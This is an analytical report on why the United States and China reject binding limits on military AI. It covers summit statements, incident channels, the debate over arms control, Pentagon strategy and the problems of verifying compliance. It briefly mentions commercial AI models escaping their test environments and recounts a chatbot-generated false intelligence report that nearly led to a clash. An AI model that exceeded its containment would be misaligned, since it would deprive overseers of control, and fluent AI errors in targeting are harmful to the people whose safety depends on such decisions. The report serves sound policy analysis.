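# Why US-China rivalry deters limits on military AI: relative advantage, Taiwan and the leader's options

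## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused on military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, command, cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Since 2024, the presidents of the United States and China have endorsed some form of human control over AI, but neither government has accepted a binding limit on what its forces may build. They have accepted a few statements and communication channels, most of them from the autumn of 2026, and have not signed some texts that dozens of other countries signed.

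*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a trade-off that both governments face. AI could give their militaries an advantage by improving the collection and analysis of intelligence, recommending what to strike, speeding up command and control, enabling vehicles to manoeuvre and find targets by themselves, and even making office work quicker. President Donald Trump has said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But officials on both sides worry about what AI could do in a crisis, above all near a decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government listed miscalculation, lost trust between states and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers.

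### Caps, conduct rules and confidence-building

News reports of a "deal on military AI" tend to run together three quite different kinds of commitment.

A capability cap limits what a state may build or field. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. A cap on military AI might limit the number of autonomous drones in service or the computing power used to train a military model.

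A conduct rule, such as "only a human may decide to launch a nuclear weapon," limits how a state uses its capabilities. A state that follows this rule can keep improving all its sensors, AI models and missiles, as long as a person makes the launch decision.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without changing military forces. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

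Governments judge all of these partly by relative gain, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Suppose the two countries agree to keep AI out of some military task, and both become safer from accidents as a result. If American systems were much better at that task than Chinese ones, the United States would have given up more, and its position relative to China would be weaker. A government that cares mainly about relative position might reject the agreement even though it would be safer with it. Caps raise this worry most because they directly limit what the two sides count and compare, while a hotline hardly raises it.

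A strict enough conduct rule can work rather like a cap. If a person had to approve every shot, for example, a swarm of drones that picks its own targets would lose much of its value. A loose rule would require countries to give up almost nothing. The exact wording therefore matters a good deal, and American and Chinese officials have not been consistent about it.

### Nuclear use, 2024 and 2025

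Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, four months after China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account that Lonergan quotes.

The statement is a narrow rule of conduct that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover conventional weapons, cyber operations, or the work that precedes a nuclear decision, such as reading early-warning sensors, judging whether an attack is real, and drawing up options for the president. AI could do most of that work while a human still formally made the decision. The statement also included no way for either side to verify that the other was complying.

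The two governments have been less willing to take part when other countries draft the text. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. The commentary's explanation is that these states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That is plausible, but the United States and China accepted such a condition in the Lima statement. Perhaps they were more willing to accept it there because the two presidents agreed the sentence between themselves, with no follow-up, which left each free to interpret it. A UN resolution gives more than a hundred other governments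 a text they can raise again the next year.

The General Assembly has also passed two broader resolutions on military AI, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both. In the second, the Assembly called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, which the UN scheduled for June 2026. Neither resolution is binding, and an exchange of views is at most a confidence-building measure.

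### The refusal at A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea had already started their own forum, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each of the three summits so far ended with a document that countries could endorse without legal obligation. The counts below are from RSIS, except the 35 first signatures at A Coruña, which are from Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

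| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 40 by late February | no | no |

Eighty-five countries attended the A Coruña summit, and fewer than half of them signed its document, even counting the late additions. It was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported.

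The text was undemanding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. Signatories would share information about how they oversee military AI at home, but only "where consistent with national security". The drafters had already dropped more demanding ideas. In September 2025 the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body attached to the process, had made five core recommendations. RSIS points out that three are missing from the final document: a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. The agreement would have made something close to the Lima sentence legally binding.

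The worry about relative gain helps explain why governments refuse even a text this mild. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Brekelmans's version, governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves in comparison with their adversaries.

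Rivalry cannot fully explain why the United States and China refused to endorse the A Coruña document, since it is non-binding, has a national-security exception and hardly limits anybody. The United States had endorsed both of the earlier documents. By February 2026 the administration in Washington had changed, and only weeks earlier the Pentagon had issued an AI strategy that put speed of adoption first. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, which made several countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable because the policies had become more concrete. China had already declined to endorse the Seoul document in 2024. RSIS treats endorsement as an indicator of how far states support limits on military AI, which seems right. The refusals are evidence of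 the two countries' attitudes, but much weaker evidence of what either would have lost by signing.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Seven months later the two governments did reach an agreement, through their trade negotiators. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Lonergan recounts that American officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Bessent argued that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" should become more transparent to each other. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of the trade consultations.

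The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced three relevant results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) both announce the first two, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The third was only an agreement to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two militaries. China's foreign ministry announced it in a one-page statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on details.

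The two governments use different names for the technology. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", which has been the Trump administration's official term for all AI since September, regardless of how capable a system is. The Chinese text has "AI" in the same places. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept using their own term. The difference matters little for a hotline, but it would be a real obstacle to a cap because negotiators would first have to agree on what they were limiting.

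Public statements also leave unclear who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, and what should happen after one, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November. A channel for "AI incidents" might cover commercial models that escape their test environments, military drones that fire by mistake, or both.

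Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, useful if they make an accident less likely to grow into a war. Lonergan does not consider them arms control in any sense. They would not slow either country's development of AI or shift the balance between them, and they have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan's classification looks correct, and it helps explain why agreement was possible.

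According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the White House talks, Xi said that the two AI powers should each play to their strengths and not put up defences against each other, that they should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that humans must keep control of it. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. But he also said at the time of the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

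### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", by which he meant AI in general.

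On 20 November, after returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same sentence he added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A little later he worded the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

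These are three different rules. A drone that selects and attacks a truck without human approval, during an air campaign that a general ordered a week earlier, would break a rule that humans must take part in "any military decisions". It would comply with a rule about launching a "major military operation", because a human launched the operation. Whether the attack on the truck counts as a "major military action" is unclear. Under the broad wording, the United States and China would have renounced most uses of fully autonomous weapons, which would be an enormous change. The narrow wording would have committed them only to not letting software start a war, which few, if any, generals in either country are likely to want.

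Bessent's wording is also weaker than that of the two presidents in Lima, who spoke of human "control" over a decision. He spoke of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who glances at a screen and presses "approve".

The Chinese accounts do not show which version Xi accepted, if any. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a fuller report in Chinese, includes the same line and adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It also says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability.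 The plan's contents on AI, if any, are not public.

Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No joint or White House text setting out the understanding is known. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The public evidence for a military agreement is therefore one paraphrase given on television by Bessent, who runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon. Xi's line about human control is compatible with that paraphrase but much vaguer. The two presidents probably discussed the subject and agreed in general terms, but none of Bessent's three wordings should be treated as the terms of a deal.

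The leaders did approve a written text that day, together with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI or repeat the 2024 sentence on human control over nuclear use, which would have fitted easily in the passage on nuclear risk. The omission is only limited evidence of the US and Chinese positions, because Russia also had to agree to the text.

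In the same interview, Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and would not be affected by it. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent could consistently defend both the understanding and a policy meant to hold back China's AI, because a rule about how armed forces use AI does not reduce the American lead.

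A formal AI dialogue was due in November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is trade, specifically tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of their tariff truce.

### What kind of commitment each one is

The table sorts the record by type and shows what each text or understanding contains. The last column gives the two governments' positions.

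| Item | Capability cap | Conduct rule | Confidence-building measure | Position of the two governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | none | general principles of responsible use | none | both endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | none | general principles of responsible use | none | United States only |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | none | human control over nuclear use | none | both agreed |
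| UN Resolution 80/23, 2025 | none | closest to this type: risks of AI in the nuclear field | none | neither voted for it |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | none | human responsibility, chains of command, testing | sharing of information on national oversight | neither endorsed |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | none | none | incident channel, AI dialogue, planned memorandum on military crisis communication | both agreed |
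| Shenzhen, November 2026 | none | human involvement in military decisions, scope unclear | none | agreed according to Bessent; Chinese accounts mention only human control of AI |

The column for capability caps is empty because none of the texts the two governments accepted or refused, including the one at A Coruña, contains such a cap.

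## The case for refusing limits while ahead

Some American strategists think the United States should refuse limits on military AI. They argue that it would lose the most from a cap because it is ahead in AI, and that it has no good reason to trust China to comply.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the fullest recent version of this case. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose in a closing note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote their survey of the state of AI, which makes the survey a poor source of facts. The survey also contains some of their arguments about verification, which readers can still judge on the merits.

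Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will do a great deal to decide which states are powerful.
2. The United States is ahead of China, especially in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them.
3. An equal limit would take more from the country that is ahead.
4. China would cheat, while American law would hold Washington to its word.
5. The United States therefore does better by moving as fast as it can and denying China the means to catch up.

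Dodge and Hochberg think independent, cutting-edge AI will be essential to any great power, for its economy as well as its armed forces. That may be right, but the country with the best models will not necessarily have the best army. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the outcome of military competition depends on how broadly an armed force integrates a capability, and that American adoption could stay confined to a few offices.

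Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing recognises the American lead, and that this explains China's enthusiasm for international rules on AI. A country that is behind gains if it can slow everyone else down while it speeds up. There is a separate dispute about how large the lead is and whether it will last.

### What an equal limit takes away

Suppose the United States has 100 units of some military AI capability and China has 60. A common ceiling of 80 would force the United States to give up 20 units and leave China free to add 20. The American lead would disappear even if both sides complied.

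This argument works only for an equal ceiling. A freeze would leave the two countries at 100 and 60. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 preserved the leaders' advantage by limiting the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. But it is hard to get the follower to accept such terms for long. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. So the premise does not hold for all caps, but it is a reasonable prediction about the caps China would be likely to accept.

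Dodge and Hochberg do not expect perfect compliance. They think American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They also doubt that Washington could prove a violation. The same AI model can go from writing a legal brief to helping with a phishing campaign within hours, without changing anything an inspector could count. Sean Durns, in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, adds that American intelligence might miss the cheating because China broke up much of the US spy network there, starting about 15 years ago.

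A country that secretly kept working on a restricted technology would also keep learning what the technology can do, while a rival that obeyed the limits would stop.

The claim about American law is weaker than it looks. A ratified treaty binds the US government, but Washington's commitments on military AI have taken forms that do not, such as a statement by two presidents or a remark on television. The United States also leaves treaties when it wants to. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and from two more arms agreements with Russia during President Trump's first term.

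The United States may keep to arms limits more out of habit than because the law requires it. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a history of a century of agreements, Dodge (2026) gives the example of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton signed in the 1990s. The Senate rejected the treaty, but the United States has followed its terms anyway. Dodge says that the country lost much of its skill in developing warheads as a result, and that Russia and China, which also signed, did not hold themselves to the same restrictions. If Dodge is right, even a non-binding limit on military AI could restrain the United States more than China.

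Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to unilaterally restrict its rivals' access to chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people instead of negotiating a treaty. This is in some tension with their argument that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, and they admit that current controls leak. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can also extract the logic of publicly released models without breaching any Pentagon system. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that an embargo still slows China down even if it leaks, whereas a poorly enforced cap slows mainly the United States. But they would then be conceding that an imperfectly enforced policy can be worth having.

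### Gray's paradox

Much of this pessimism comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked because it cannot. His "arms control paradox" holds that the more two countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in agreeing on limits that matter.

David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official who now works at the same institute as Dodge, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms agreement with Britain or France. It might need one with China, he says, but China wants to change the international order that the United States wants to preserve, and is arming to do so. He therefore supports talking to Beijing but not negotiating with it. By that standard, the incident channel of September 2026 would be harmless and a cap would be a mistake.

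Gray was surely right that a treaty cannot remove the quarrel that led two countries to arm. Trachtenberg's main historical example is also a problem for supporters of arms control. In 1972 American officials hoped that the ABM Treaty, by limiting missile defences, would dissuade Moscow from building large offensive forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of missiles designed to destroy American forces came afterwards.

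But the paradox holds only if the rivals have no common interests. The Soviet Union and the United States were bitter enemies, yet both wanted to avoid an unintended nuclear war. An academic roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, describes the aims of Cold War arms control as making war less likely, limiting the violence if it came, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. Rivals can share these aims without liking each other. According to the roundtable, even critics had to admit that negotiations reduced suspicion. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that debates about arms control are divided by different assumptions about its ultimate purpose.

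Gray's thesis is also hard to test because it classes agreements between rivals as either impossible or unimportant. A defender of Gray can call a cap impossible if the United States and China refuse it, and unimportant if they sign and keep it.

Even Dodge would accept some arms control. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* ends by proposing arms control "tailored" to each opponent, with a red team (a group assigned to attack the government's assumptions) advising every negotiation. Dodge would prefer no agreements to agreements made without these precautions.

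### The Pentagon's version

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has turned a similar view of competition into orders. On 9 January 2026 he signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The public text does not name China or discuss treaties or arms control. But an official who shared its assumptions would find it hard to accept almost any limit on military AI.

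The central assumption is that military AI is a "race". Hegseth expects this race to last "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". If the race has no end, the leader can never safely slow down. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, observes that Hegseth does not argue that an arms race exists, but uses the phrase in a passage about system architecture as though everyone had already agreed.

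Hegseth then tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or operators intend. In a military setting, imperfect alignment could cover anything from a misleading summary to a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle. The public text contains no estimate of either risk and no exception for the more dangerous uses.

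The practical orders follow from that ranking:

- The Pentagon's digital and AI office must arrange for the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. In the passage on "blockers", Hegseth groups testing and certification with contracting, hiring and other policies that can slow things down.
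- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- New AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", so that a company cannot impose narrower limits of its own.

An international limit would look like another blocker, and one that is especially hard to remove. The board can waive a departmental rule at its next monthly meeting, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor if an AI company insists on restrictions. But the board presumably could not waive a ratified treaty, and changing one would require China's consent.

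The department has not moved as quickly as Hegseth wants. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, found that the services' security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer, which is incompatible with a 30-day rule. Hegseth also gave seven priority projects six months to hold their first demonstrations, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that July deadline. Congress had already required a policy on AI security and a team to assess AI models, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive either requirement.

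Later policy gives more space to safety. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" but also requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry write that it orders the deployment of new models within a month, but the public text has no such deadline. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) still describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, which seems fair. The administration later accepted an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, an understanding about human involvement, but neither requires the Pentagon to slow down.

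### Did China keep the 2015 cyber agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg's main evidence that China would cheat is how China has behaved under trade agreements and how Germany and the Soviet Union behaved under arms treaties. China's promise to the United States about hacking is a closer precedent.

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that press leaks in the weeks before Xi's visit had suggested the White House was considering sanctions, and that the threat seemed to have worked. The agreement restricted only this conduct, so both countries could keep building hacking tools and spying on each other's armed forces.

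Chinese commercial hacking did fall. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* counts more than 60 active operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen at about the time of the two presidents' agreement and only a handful later. Most of the fall therefore came before the agreement, and the article concludes that the deal locked in a trend already well under way. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports several competing explanations from former officials and experts, including that commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government.

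Early checks on compliance were mixed but fairly encouraging. Fortune (2016) reported that the security firm FireEye had found at least two American companies that Chinese hackers had breached that year. The hackers had left themselves a way back in, but FireEye had seen no evidence that they had stolen data. An Obama administration official still would not say that China was complying fully.

By 2018 the accusations were much stronger. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the US Trade Representative had declared China in violation of the agreement, while the State Department was still "monitoring" the matter. Segal and Laskai, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, described commercial hacking as a point of contention again after a three-year hiatus. Segal also reported that an Australian Strategic Policy Institute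 review found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany.

A report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2018), however, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms, partly because the terms were so ambiguous. The agreement allowed hacking to help the Chinese air force but not to help a Chinese manufacturer, and stealing an aircraft design could help either one.

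China seems to have held back for two or three years, whatever its reasons, and then resumed, which does not fit the claim that it signs agreements intending to ignore them from the start. By the time it resumed, Washington was putting tariffs on Chinese goods, so Beijing may have felt that it had less to lose. The resumption is still bad news for anyone who wants a long-lasting cap. American companies could also find intruders in their own networks, but nobody would discover a secret military AI model that way.

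### When a half-kept agreement is worth having

Asked whether China was violating the 2015 anti-hacking agreement, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency replied, "We think they are", but added that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (Reuters, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). Even if the agreement caused only part of that drop, the United States may well have been better off with a promise that China was breaking than with no promise.

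Let B be what the United States gains if China keeps an agreement, and L what it loses if China cheats, both compared with having no agreement. If the probability of cheating is p, the agreement is worth making when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is less than B / (B + L).

L was close to zero for the 2015 agreement. American officials had long said that the United States did not steal secrets to help its companies, so Washington gave up almost nothing. An agreement is worth making if the chance of cheating is below about 91% when L is a tenth of B, or below 10% when L is nine times B.

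Dodge and Hochberg in effect put both L, the loss if China cheats, and p, the probability that it does, very high for military AI, because they think AI will decide who is powerful and that China is nearly certain to cheat. With those values, refusing a cap is the right choice. The values are much less plausible for a narrow conduct rule that American forces already follow. L depends mostly on how far China could get ahead before Washington noticed and responded. Dodge thinks this could take a long time because leaders who have celebrated an agreement are reluctant to tell voters that the other side is breaking it.

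### The leader's own accidents

Refusing limits does not protect the United States from its own mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes one such mistake from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

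Four sources gave CNN the details, according to Ornedo (2026) in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a formal report, which circulated widely in the military. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and found that the report was false. The Pentagon would not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

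If the account is accurate, the United States came close to an armed confrontation with China because of a chatbot's error. No rival had gained an advantage, and moving faster would not have helped. The case is evidence against Hegseth's view that delay is the greater danger, at least for AI that informs decisions about using force.

This evidence is weaker support for an agreement with China. Washington could require a human analyst to check every AI-written claim against the original intelligence without asking Beijing for anything. Supporters of speed could accept that rule and still oppose a treaty, but they cannot easily combine careful checking with a doctrine that treats checking as delay. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the 30-day rule may defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn not to trust models whose failures nobody has mapped and stop using them.

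They also worry about the opposite error, in which people defer too readily to a fluent machine that supplies exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, US Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir targeting platform, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets. Testing at that scale needs staff, but Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

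## The case for narrow agreements that leave the lead intact

Some American strategists want the United States to stay ahead of China in military AI but also favour agreements with Beijing that would make accidents less dangerous for both countries without slowing either one down.

Jacob Stokes, a former White House adviser, and Daniel Remler make this case in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They want the two governments to reaffirm human control over nuclear use and have experts work out what that means in practice. The talks would then extend to conventional weapons, perhaps starting from the American principles for military AI that 54 other countries support. They aim to prevent accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". Stokes and two colleagues had already argued in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on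 military AI, US should set the standards* that Washington should look for common ground with China while still pursuing superiority.

Stokes and Remler think military AI is the easiest AI topic for the two countries to discuss, because both fear a war that neither intended. Distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents hinders talks about AI misuse, and commercial competition hinders talks about the AI industry.

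Supporters of narrow agreements accept that China's record on the 2015 cyber agreement is a reason for vigilance. But the Pentagon already has a policy on the military use of AI, so American diplomats can press China to adopt practices that American forces already follow. That keeps L, the American loss if China cheats, small. The agreement must still bring a real benefit, and one that requires no sacrifice may not achieve anything.

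Lonergan observes that the new US-China channels leave the balance of AI power unchanged. On this view, that is a point in the channels' favour, because a government that refuses to fall behind can accept them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They see confidence-building measures as a Cold War tool that governments can use in the meantime.

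### Inspectors can learn too much

With a capability cap, however, a country that complies while its rival cheats falls behind, so each side would want proof of compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why proof is hard to get even when both governments would gain from a deal.

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could both save the money they would spend on an arms race by agreeing to the settlement it would eventually force on them. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

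In their model, one state might build a weapon and another state watches it:

1. Without a deal, the first state arms. The second tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. Arming and fighting both waste resources.
2. A deal saves those resources, and the watching state can offer some of the savings as a reward for restraint.
3. The first state will still cheat if it has a good enough chance of finishing the weapon before anyone notices. The watching state therefore needs some minimum chance of catching it.
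4. Spies and satellites sometimes provide that chance. Where they don't, inspectors can.
5. Inspectors also see other things, such as how a base is defended. The more they see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race.
6. Beyond some point, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The first state knows this and refuses to open up that far.

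A deal with inspections is possible only if the least openness that would deter cheating is still safe for the country that opens up.

If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring secret cheating is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival catches the programme if it has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k. G is what the weapon is worth to the cheater compared with the deal collapsing, and S is the reward the cheater loses once the cheating comes out. Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If λ is 0.2, the rival needs at least a 37.5% chance of catching the programme in each period. If λ is 0.3, it needs about 71%. So the rival needs to watch much more closely for a capability that a country can build quickly.

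The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as the programme succeeds. This is reasonable when a country tests a nuclear weapon, but a military could keep a better AI targeting model secret until a war. The trade-off for AI is therefore probably worse than the formula implies.

One of Coe and Vaynman's main cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003.

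It is hard to say how often this trade-off is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman find it in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that does not prove the rivals would otherwise have made a deal. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the leader's worry about equal ceilings is easier to resolve than the risk of what inspections reveal. Governments can negotiate an unequal ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922, but they can't take back what an inspector learns about the layout of a base.

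### Why software makes this worse

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be most severe for capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets. They think warships should be easier to limit than equally important cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. Military AI resembles cyber weapons much more than it resembles warships.

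AI software is easy to alter. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. If only the software differs, a country can install the banned version after the inspectors have left. Devices that monitor the software continuously might solve this, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert that the other side might mistake for cheating.

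A trained model is also a file that anyone with access can copy. An inspector who confirms that it is missing from one server still doesn't know whether copies exist on others. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a military could use the copies in many places. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that limits on computing power work best at the training stage.

Much of the relevant equipment is also civilian. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed size, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of use. From the same information, they could work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a war and where the bottlenecks are. *Mechanisms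 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of possible checks, rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but describes secrecy and a lack of political will as likely to be large barriers.

Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under one Cold War missile treaty, they used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

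Better monitoring technology may not help much. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools for checking compliance can also be used for espionage. Daley applies this to AI, arguing that with good enough analysis, even summary records of chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The monitored country then hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and the other side asks for more access.

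Governments also have to decide how much doubt about compliance they will accept. Daley cites the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

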